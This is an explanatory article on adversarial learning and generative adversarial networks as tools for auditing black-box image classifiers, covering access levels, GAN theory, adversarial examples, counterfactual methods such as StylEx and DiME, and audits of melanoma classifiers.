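# Adversarial learning and generative adversarial networks for monitoring black-box machine-learning models

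## Black-box models and the two-player training game

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has tuned until the function gives acceptable outputs on a set of examples. A credit scorer turns an applicant's record into a score, and an image classifier turns a photograph's pixels into a label. The people affected by such a model, and often the people who built it, can see its outputs but can't explain them. One way to study the model is adversarial learning, in which a second model works against the first. The second model may build inputs that the first gets wrong, or learn to detect when the first one's outputs have changed. The best-known adversarial method is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One produces synthetic examples, and the other distinguishes them from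 real ones.

The model under examination is the target. The auditor examines it and can be a person, an organisation, or a model trained for the job. An audit in this sense does not change the target.

### Secrecy and incomprehension

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call a classifier a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives no clue to that reasoning. Their examples mix two different problems. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Another model, COMPAS, scores the risk that an offender will reoffend, and the company Northpointe kept it as a trade secret. ProPublica's journalists found that it rated black people who did not reoffend as high-risk twice as often as white people who did not. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy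 around a score like COMPAS, but it would do very little to explain the wolf classifier, because a network's weights are not labelled with the features they detect, such as snow.

### Levels of access

An auditor with the least access sends an input and receives a bare decision. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) sets up a fairness audit on those terms. The provider's model is a function $h$ that returns 0 or 1, and the auditor, without the model, its training data, its code or its documentation, has to estimate the demographic parity gap

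$$P(h(X)=1\mid A=1)-P(h(X)=1\mid A=0),$$

the difference in the rate of positive answers between two groups that a protected attribute $A$, such as sex, separates. If 60 of 100 people in one group get a yes and 45 of 100 in the other, the estimate is 15 percentage points. Labels are enough for that.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, build a ladder upward from the bare output. Next come the raw scores or log probabilities behind the decision, then the activations (intermediate values) of the network's last hidden layer, then those of the layers before it, back to the first. Gradients do not appear on their ladder, but they matter a great deal to adversarial methods. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, match kinds of access to the techniques they permit, and putting the two schemes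 together gives roughly this:

| What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Test sets, comparisons between groups, hand-made attacks, training a copy |
| Probabilities or raw scores | Searches that follow small changes in a score |
| Gradients | Gradient-based attacks, training a generator through the target |
| Activations and weights | Study of internal mechanisms, attacks on hidden layers |
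| Permission to fine-tune (train further) | Tests for dormant capabilities |
| Code, data, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

Black-box access usually means query access, in which an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means full access to the system. Grey-box access covers such a wide range in between, from a few probabilities to hidden activations, that it is safer to state what the auditor receives. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters.

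Many of the methods depend on access to gradients. A gradient lists, for every number in the input, how fast the output moves when that number changes slightly. An auditor who sees probabilities can estimate it by changing one number slightly, querying the model again, recording how far the probability moved, and repeating this for every number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so one estimate takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. If the auditor sees only labels, the estimate is nearly always zero, because such a small change almost never changes the label. Someone with the target's code and weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network, using the standard backpropagation algorithm. Better query strategies exist, but they still take more work than a backward pass.

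Outside evaluators mostly work near the top of that table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written-out reasoning added, and give them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper therefore grades access by the information and time evaluators get, as well as by what they can do to the model.

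Researchers disagree about whether query access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the necessary minimum, since repeated queries are easy to make and the answers are direct evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient because the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover, the auditor's choice of queries biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Both claims can be true, since query access may be necessary without being sufficient. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each further level of access adds and found that it depends on the audit task.

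### "Black box" can mean "any architecture"

Papers on explaining classifiers use "black-box" more loosely, which can badly mislead someone who has only query access. Many of their methods don't require the auditor to understand the model, but do require having the model itself. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for "any classifier that admits class probabilities and a gradient". The title is fair in that the method, unlike some earlier ones, works regardless of how many layers the classifier has or how they connect, but a company's public interface does not normally provide gradients. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), also needs gradients, because it trains a GAN with a loss that runs through the classifier's output.

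### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into a synthetic example $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an example and returns the probability that it came from the real data. They liken the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. Formally,

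$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real data. The first term is high when $D$ gives real examples a probability near 1, the second when it gives synthetic ones a probability near 0. Training the discriminator pushes $V$ up. Training the generator pushes it down, and only the second term responds.

Hold the generator still, write $q$ for the distribution of its output, and the best discriminator has an exact form. At a given $x$, answering $y$ contributes $p(x)\log y+q(x)\log(1-y)$ to the total. The derivative, $p(x)/y-q(x)/(1-y)$, is zero at

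$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Suppose that 30% of real examples and 10% of generated ones are of a particular kind, so $p=0.3$ and $q=0.1$. The discriminator's best output for these examples is $0.3/0.4=0.75$. In natural logarithms, this output contributes −0.225 to the objective, compared with −0.277 for an output of 0.5 and −0.262 for 0.9. The best output also gives the ratio of the two frequencies, since $0.75/0.25=3$ and examples of this kind are three times as common in the real data. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates how much more common an example is in one source than in the other, without anyone having to write down either distribution.

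Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, and $V$ reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$, about −1.386. In the example, suppose there is just one other kind, making up 70% of the real data and 90% of the generated data. Then $V$ is about −1.321, and a perfect discriminator shown single examples from an even mixture of real and generated data would be right 60% of the time. So a generator can make something a third as often as it should while raising $V$ only slightly.

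In training, the two networks take turns. Each round draws a batch of real examples and a batch of latent codes, updates the discriminator with $k$ steps of gradient ascent, and then updates the generator with one step of gradient descent; Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients. Early in training, when the fakes are crude, $D(G(z))$ is close to 0 and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any signal. The remedy was to have the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much steeper slope at the start.

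The proof that the game ends with $q=p$ assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Neither assumption holds in real training. If the discriminator's output stays at ½, we can't tell from that alone whether the two sources match or the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

The best-known failure of this game is mode collapse, in which the generator fails to produce some kinds of example it should cover. A GAN trained on handwritten digits, for instance, might produce only zeros. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it arises when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, so that many latent codes produce the same output. For an auditor, mode collapse reduces coverage, the share of the target's relevant behaviour, or of its failures, that an audit reaches.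 If the generator never draws a seven, the audit will miss any errors the target makes on sevens. A GAN also gives no explicit formula for $q(x)$, so the auditor cannot simply look up which examples the generator rarely or never produces.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Half a year before the first GAN, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also make a second network, trained on a different subset of the data, misclassify the image. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition, a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$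 that is a very small distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$ from a real input $x$ and for which the network gives the wrong output.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe for making them,

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),$$

where $J$ is the network's loss (its measure of error), $\theta$ its weights and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel moves by the same small $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the loss grow. Their explanation for why this works is almost disappointingly simple. A unit that adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$ shifts by $\varepsilon mn$ when all the inputs move the right way at once. Take $\varepsilon=0.007$, $m=0.01$ and the 150,528 numbers of the image above: no pixel moves by more than 0.007, and the sum moves by about 10.5. Neural networks, they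 argued, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, one of their networks got 89.4% of such examples wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Adversarial training feeds examples like these back into the training set. When Goodfellow and colleagues did so, making fresh ones against the current version of the network as it learned, the error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure in its general form:

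$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause for a given network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by taking many small gradient steps and pulling the result back into $S$ after each. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks with full access to the network and 64% against weaker attacks without it. An auditor limited to the weaker attacks would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness.

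Examining a target means solving the inner problem with $\theta$ fixed. The outer step changes $\theta$ and produces a different network, which the old findings only partly describe. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy retrained a network, it had an error rate of 19.6% on adversarial examples made against the original, while the original had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made against the retrained network. A repaired model needs to be attacked again, because a good score on the old failures may show only that the model has learned those cases. An audit also differs from the GAN game because its target never adapts. There is no equilibrium to reach, and the search stops when the auditor runs out of queries, time or ideas.

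### Where the frozen target goes

Some part of the second model's training or the auditor's search still has to depend on the target. There are four common ways to arrange this, listed here in order of the access they need.

The target model's answers can serve as samples for a discriminator. An auditor who collects answers in March and June can train a discriminator to tell the two batches apart, using only the answers themselves. By the formula for $D^*$, a score of 0.75 means that an answer was three times as common in March as in June. Goyal and colleagues use a similar method, training a network to distinguish a classifier's true response to a query from one that its developer has swapped in from a different input.

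The black-box model can also act as a teacher. The auditor sends it inputs, records its answers and trains a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, on the pairs. Guidotti and colleagues score such a copy by its fidelity, which is calculated like accuracy except that the target's answer counts as the correct one. If the target is wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect copy has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a model that is always right has only 90% fidelity. This method also needs only query access, and it gives the auditor a network whose gradients can be computed directly.

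A search for failures maximises the target's error. It can run over small changes to a real example, as in the inner problem above, or over the latent codes of a pretrained generator $G$, looking for the $z$ that maximises the target's error on $G(z)$. Gradients make the search much faster, but Mądry and colleagues also discuss attacks that use no gradients and only evaluate the target on chosen inputs. Searching latent codes keeps the inputs realistic, but it misses failures on inputs the generator can't produce.

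The most demanding arrangement writes the target into the generator's own loss. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a generator $g$ with two groups of latent numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to maximise

$$C(\alpha,Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big).$$

$C$ is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and the target's answer $Y$, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated examples resemble real data, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to $C$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the generator finds combinations that influence the target but never occur in reality, and if it is too high, $C$ has little effect on training. The image generator is a variational autoencoder, not a GAN, but the target would enter a GAN's loss in the same way. At every training step, gradients pass backward through the target into the generator, but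 only the generator's weights change. After training, $\alpha$ holds the features that affect the target's answer, and raising or lowering one of these numbers produces images that show what the target responds to.

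## Generators that show what a classifier responds to

An adversarial example shows that a classifier makes a mistake but usually not why, because the change looks like noise. An auditor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on a lesion or on the patient's age needs a change that a person can see and name. A counterfactual is made for this purpose by changing an input just enough to alter the classifier's output.

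That definition alone doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the search for a counterfactual $x'$ of an input $x$ as minimising

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{pred}}(f(x'),y')+D(x',x).$$

The first term falls as the target $f$ approaches the desired answer $y'$, and $D$ is the distance from the original. An adversarial example makes both terms small because it flips the answer while barely changing the image. However, it fails a third requirement, plausibility, which means that the change could occur between real images. Real photographs do not differ by a faint pattern tuned to one network. Retraining the target to resist such patterns gives more meaningful changes, but robust classifiers are often much less accurate, and an audit cannot change the target.

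Another way to keep images plausible is to use a generator, because the search can then only reach images that the generator produces. If the latent code has 512 numbers, the search adjusts those numbers instead of every pixel value, and almost all patterns of pixel noise are out of reach.

### Searching among realistic images

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, carried out this search with a generator $G$ and an encoder, a network that turns an existing image into a latent code. The encoder supplies the starting point. Gradient steps then adjust the code $z$ to reduce

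$$\mathcal{L}(x,G(z))+\lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)),y'),$$

where the first term keeps the new image close to the original and the second pushes the target towards the other label. The search stops when the label switches. In a two-dimensional demonstration, all the data lie on a parabola and a straight line separates the two classes. The adversarial search leaves the parabola on its way to the line, while the latent search follows the curve and crosses where real data could cross.

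Joshi and colleagues used the method to look for bias in classifiers of hair colour. They trained one classifier on all the black-haired and blond faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and deliberately biased another by training it on only black-haired men and blond women. They then made counterfactuals for both and ran a separate gender classifier on them. Gender changed along with hair colour in 17% of the counterfactuals for the first model and 43% for the biased one. Among blond women, the shares were 4.8% and 50.2%. The biased model was also less accurate, at 91.6% compared with 99.3%, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem, but only the counterfactuals showed that it involved gender.

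Even for the first model, which was trained on all the available faces, the search changed the gender of 45.5% of the black-haired men it turned blond. The shares for men, women and everyone together imply that only about 6% of the blond faces were of men. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat male features as evidence against blond hair, or the generator may have been bad at drawing blond men. The percentage is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The same doubt applies to all the methods that follow, because a counterfactual depends on the generator and its training data as well as on the target.

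### One knob that changes everything at once

In xGEMs, every image needs a search of its own. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, looked for a single direction $\theta$ in latent space that would work for all images. They took BigGAN, a GAN already trained on a large set of everyday photographs, and MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable an image is. Both stayed fixed. They trained only $\theta$, to minimise

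$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(A(G(z+s\theta))-(A(G(z))+s)\big)^2\big],$$

where $A$ is MemNet's score and $s$ the requested change in it. After training on 400,000 random latent codes, the direction worked fairly well: MemNet's score rose by 0.68 for each unit requested, so a request for 0.2 more delivered about 0.14.

In the resulting picture series, as MemNet's score rises, the subject grows, moves to the centre and becomes rounder or squarer, the background becomes less cluttered, and the colours brighten and shift towards red. Goetschalckx and colleagues also tested whether people remembered the higher-scoring images better. In a memory game on Amazon's crowdwork platform, players pressed a key when an image reappeared, and they recognised more of the repeats at every step up in $s$. This is a stricter check than most explanation methods get, although MemNet's own scores would have been enough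 for an audit of MemNet.

The method changes all these features together, so if a burger becomes larger, brighter, rounder and redder, the series doesn't show which change raised the score. The method also starts from images that the GAN has made, so without an encoder it can't explain the target's output for a particular real photograph.

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) fixed the second problem in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. They added an encoder and trained a conditional GAN, whose generator receives an extra input along with the latent code. Here that input is the probability that the target should assign to the new image. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. With ten bins, an auditor can start from an image the target scores at 0.35 and request versions at 0.45, 0.55 and so on across the decision boundary. Training adds three terms to the usual adversarial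 loss. The first penalises any gap between the requested probability and the one the target gives. The other two penalise failure to recover the original image when no change is requested and when a change is made and then reversed.

In their own motivating example, a physician wants to know whether an Alzheimer's classifier responds to signs of disease or merely to signs of age. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration finds only one pathway across the decision boundary. If that pathway makes the brain look both older and sicker, the physician still can't tell which change the classifier responds to.

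O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, whose objective the previous section set out, separate the latent numbers that affect the target from those that don't. They start with only unconstrained numbers, adding more until the generator reproduces the data as well as it can. Then they convert these to influential numbers one at a time, raising the weight on realism after each conversion, and stop when another conversion adds no influence over the target. They measure influence by mutual information, which ordinarily shows only correlation. Here it is a causal measure because they assume that the latent numbers are independent, so changing one does not change the others. A trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption. *Explaining in Style* calls this the closest earlier method in spirit to its own, but notes that it works only on small images and does not demonstrate explanations that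 combine several changes.

### How StylEx builds the target into a GAN

StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator converts the latent code into numbers called style coordinates before producing the image. A single coordinate often controls a single visible feature, such as whether a mouth is open. An ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the target classifier, so its coordinates may not capture the features that affect the classifier's output. StylEx therefore trains a new StyleGAN2 for each target, using four networks.

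The encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into a latent code. The target $C$, whose weights never change, classifies the same image. The generator $G$ receives the code and the target's output side by side, converts them into style coordinates and draws a reconstruction, $x'=G(E(x),C(x))$. The fourth network is an ordinary discriminator. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together on the sum of four losses:

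$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\mathcal{L}_{reg}+\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual adversarial loss between generator and discriminator. $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is StyleGAN2's regularization term, which keeps the image changing at a steady rate as the latent code changes. $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ makes $x'$ resemble $x$ by penalizing differences in their pixels, in a measure of perceived similarity, and in the codes that the encoder assigns to them.

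The last term is the classifier loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}=D_{KL}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they agree. Suppose the target gives a retina a 95% probability of disease. If the reconstruction gets 90%, the loss is about 0.02. If it gets 5%, the loss is about 2.65. The generator can therefore no longer leave out a detail that the target depends on, however small the detail is.

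In one test on retinal photographs, the target detected diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When the developers trained the system without giving the generator the target's output and without the classifier loss, the images it produced collapsed to one class, healthy. The signs of disease are small and local, so omitting them barely changes the remaining losses. Suppose a lesion covers one pixel in a thousand and differs from healthy tissue by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 0.0003 to the average pixel error. The discriminator could in principle detect that diseased retinas were missing, but it would have to learn to recognise lesions with no training signal that singles them out. A person looking through the samples could easily miss this form of mode collapse, because every image is a convincing retina.

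The classifier loss also carries a risk, because it trains the generator on gradients that pass through the target, the same gradients that produce adversarial examples. The generator could in principle change the target's output by adding a faint pattern alongside the visible feature. The discriminator and the other losses discourage this but do not rule it out. If glasses appear to make the target classify a face as older, the finding is worth confirming with photographs of the same people with and without glasses.

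### AttFind: searching for the attributes that matter

Training produces many style coordinates, most of them irrelevant to any one decision. AttFind, the search procedure in *Explaining in Style*, finds the few that change the target's output most. It starts with images that the target does not assign to a chosen class, such as cats when the class is "dog". For each image, it changes each coordinate in each direction, generates the new image, and records how much the target's logit for "dog" (the raw score before conversion to a probability) rises.

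The following table has four cats and four style coordinates. All its numbers are invented.

| Coordinate and direction | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, up | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A, down | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| B, up | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B, down | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| C, up | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
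| C, down | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| D, up | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D, down | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Coordinate D has the highest average, but AttFind discards it because the score rises whether D is raised or lowered, so neither direction alone means "more like a dog". The largest remaining average is 1.5, for raising A, so A becomes the first attribute. If the threshold for a large effect is 2, raising A increases the score by more than the threshold on cats 1 and 2, so AttFind counts them as explained and removes them.

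On the two remaining cats, the average effect is 0.2 for raising B and 1.45 for raising C. C therefore becomes the second attribute, although B had a much larger average effect in the full table. B affected the same cats as A, so it would have added little. Raising C explains cat 3. If the auditor asked for two attributes, the search ends here with cat 4 unexplained.

AttFind needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, but it takes many queries. With 1,000 coordinates and 250 images, the first round takes 500,000 queries, plus those for the unchanged images. Later rounds can reuse the results.

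To explain one decision, the auditor can rank the attributes by their effect on that image alone, which often gives a different order from the average ranking across images. The auditor can also alter attributes one by one, each time choosing the one that pushes the classifier most towards another class, until the decision flips. In one example, a leaf changed class only after three alterations, each with a small effect by itself.

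### How many decisions flipped

The main test counted how many of 1,000 random images for each classifier changed class after at most ten attribute changes. The two comparison methods were AttFind on a GAN trained without the target and an earlier method by Zongze Wu and colleagues, which selects the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the two labels.

| Target's task | StylEx | AttFind, GAN trained without target | Wu's selection, ordinary GAN |
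|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Age, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Gender, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

Training the GAN with the target classifier made a very large difference on leaves and retinas but almost none on faces, presumably because any good face generator already covers beards, glasses and wrinkles. Only this training needs gradients. Going by these figures, an auditor who has a face classifier's scores but not its gradients could use an independently trained GAN and lose less than one percentage point. With the same method, an auditor of the retinal classifier would have found nothing, and might have concluded that the classifier had no visible attributes to find.

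The result for cats and dogs is low for a different reason. The two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are rarely enough, and it took 40 to change the classifier's decision on 94% of the images.

A flip is good evidence about the target classifier, since that classifier labeled the altered image itself. But *Explaining in Style* stresses that a changed output may reflect a bias in the classifier's training and need not match a change in the true label. The flip rate also doesn't show whether people can understand the attributes, so the developers ran a two-part user study.

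In the first part, participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. With the StylEx attributes, they were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 91.6% for leaves and 93.3% for cats and dogs. With Wu's attributes, they were right 78.3%, 85%, 91% and 65% of the time, respectively. In the second part, other participants described an attribute in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions had a word in common, compared with fewer than half of Wu's. So people can recognise and name the attributes, but neither task tested whether this helped them predict the target's next output.

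### Explanations from labels alone

Some generator-based methods need neither gradients nor scores. In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) built one, ABELE, around an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The discriminator takes codes instead of images as input and learns to distinguish the codes of real images from codes drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The encoder trains until the two are hard to separate, so a random code then has a good chance of decoding into a sensible image.

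ABELE explains one decision by encoding the image and using a genetic algorithm to generate nearby codes, some that keep the target's label and some that change it. It discards codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decodes the rest and labels the resulting images with the target. A decision tree trained on these codes and labels serves as a surrogate for the target, valid only near this image. The branch that contains the original gives a rule for its label, and the nearest branches with another label show what would have to change. ABELE then decodes new codes that satisfy these rules into images, some with the original's label and some ("counter-exemplars") with another.

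ABELE needs only labels, so it can explain a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradient. Guidotti and colleagues tested it on a random forest and a neural network for each of three image sets, and reported better fidelity and stability than existing explainers. The images were small, at most 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the only colour set, the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose from 20.3 on its training images to 45.1 on new ones, so the generated images that the target classifier labelled for this set were rather poor copies of real ones. The rules also refer to unnamed latent numbers, so the user has to work out from the pictures what changed.

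*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a GAN. Its encoder splits each image into a class code and an individual code, and training swaps the class codes of two images from different classes. If some class features remain in the individual code, the swapped image combines parts of both classes and the discriminator penalises it as unrealistic, which pushes those features into the class code. A second swap must restore the original classes. The auditor then moves an image's class code step by step towards the other class until the target classifier's label changes. The method can train on only inputs and the target's outputs, but the class code may capture any feature that correlates with the label, including features the target does not use.

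### From GANs to diffusion models

Since about 2022, most of this work has used diffusion models. Oueslati and colleagues say they are the standard choice because GANs are often unstable to train and variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

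where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows. At $a_t=0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it a little at a time. Starting from pure noise, many such steps produce a new image. There is no discriminator and no contest, only a prediction task with a known right answer.

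Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) describe DiME, the method in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, as the first to make counterfactuals with a diffusion model. DiME adds noise to a real photograph for 60 of the diffusion model's 200 steps, which blurs the details but keeps the general layout. As it removes the noise, it uses the target's gradient at each step to move the image towards the desired class, and a second gradient to keep it close to the original. If the finished image does not change the target's predicted class, DiME starts over with a stronger pull towards the desired class.

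The target has learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is close to useless. DiME therefore finishes the denoising at every step, without guidance, to get a clean image to show the target. This takes 60 runs of the diffusion model from step 60, another 59 from step 59, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 per counterfactual. The extra computation is justified, because the full method flipped the target's answer in 97.9% of attempts, compared with only 19.7% when the gradients came from the noisy images. As a baseline, adding and removing noise with no guidance at all flipped 8.6%, so a few answers change just because the image has been through the diffusion model.

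DiME's pictures were far more realistic than those of earlier methods. The standard measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are closer. For counterfactuals that add or remove a smile, DiME scored 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, the best earlier method, 35.8 for progressive exaggeration and 66.9 for a later version of xGEMs. Part of the gain comes from starting with a half-preserved photograph, since the earlier methods compressed the whole image into a small latent code and lost detail. Repeated runs on one photograph also varied more than DiVE's, which helps an auditor who wants to see several ways of crossing the boundary.

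DiME achieved a roughly tenfold gain in realism over DiVE, but was only slightly better at revealing correlations between smiling and other facial attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues measured this by comparing the correlations in the data set's labels with those among the changes that the counterfactuals made, then adding up the differences. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, where lower is better. This measure is valid only if the target model has learned the correlations in its data. If the model did not use one of them, an accurate set of counterfactuals would score worse. Checking an explanation properly requires a known-answer control, which is a model built so that the auditor knows in advance what it responds to.

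StylEx needs a new GAN for every classifier it explains, whereas DiME can use one diffusion model, trained once without labels, for any classifier of the same kind of image. However, DiME needs the classifier's gradients for every explanation, while StylEx needs them only during training. Both need a large collection of suitable images, which an outside auditor may not have. For an auditor, DiME's main disadvantage is that it lacks StylEx's style coordinates. It returns a finished picture in which several things may have changed, with no list of attributes to test one at a time, and in that respect it is closer to GANalyze.

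Much of the later research aims to regain speed and control. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step, but *FiRe* (2026) notes that errors in the estimate can make the target's gradients unstable. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, first locate the region that matters to the target, prune the gradient accordingly, and use a diffusion model to turn the result into a realistic edit. *MaskDiME* (2026) also confines the edit, using masks that it computes from the target's gradients as it edits, and needs no extra training. Masks suit a smile, which occupies one part of the face, but are likely to help less with age. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the target's gradients for age were spread over the whole face, and suspected that this was why DiME preserved people's identity less well when it changed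 their age.

Other methods steer the diffusion model by adjusting the text that conditions it, some without using direct gradients from the target. *FiRe* objects that these methods bring in conditioning or supervision from outside the target, which again makes it hard to tell whether a change comes from the target or from the generator.

Oueslati and colleagues come closest to restoring separate attributes. Their system has a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on or off while the image is generated. On CelebA, they report flip rates that match or exceed those of earlier diffusion methods, with smaller changes to the image. They achieve this by building the classifier into the diffusion model, so the counterfactuals explain that built-in classifier, and an auditor cannot use them to explain someone else's finished model.

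## Audits of medical image classifiers, and tests of the audits themselves

Medicine is a good place to try counterfactuals on real targets because dermatology offices and phone apps already use image classifiers, and a doctor can judge whether a feature that changes the output is related to the disease. These classifiers may also have learned to rely on the wrong features. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical markings on the skin raised the melanoma scores of a certified network. The network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly calls harmless, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

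### Five dermatology classifiers

Alex DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford University audited five classifiers that judge whether a picture of a skin lesion shows melanoma. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from Washington's Allen School of computer science, the five included two consumer phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and an early version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier that was later approved in Europe.

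The team used an enhanced version of progressive exaggeration, in which a generator redraws an image so that the target classifier gives a requested output. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and made thousands of pairs of altered images. Both images in a pair resembled the same original lesion, but the classifier labeled one benign and the other malignant.

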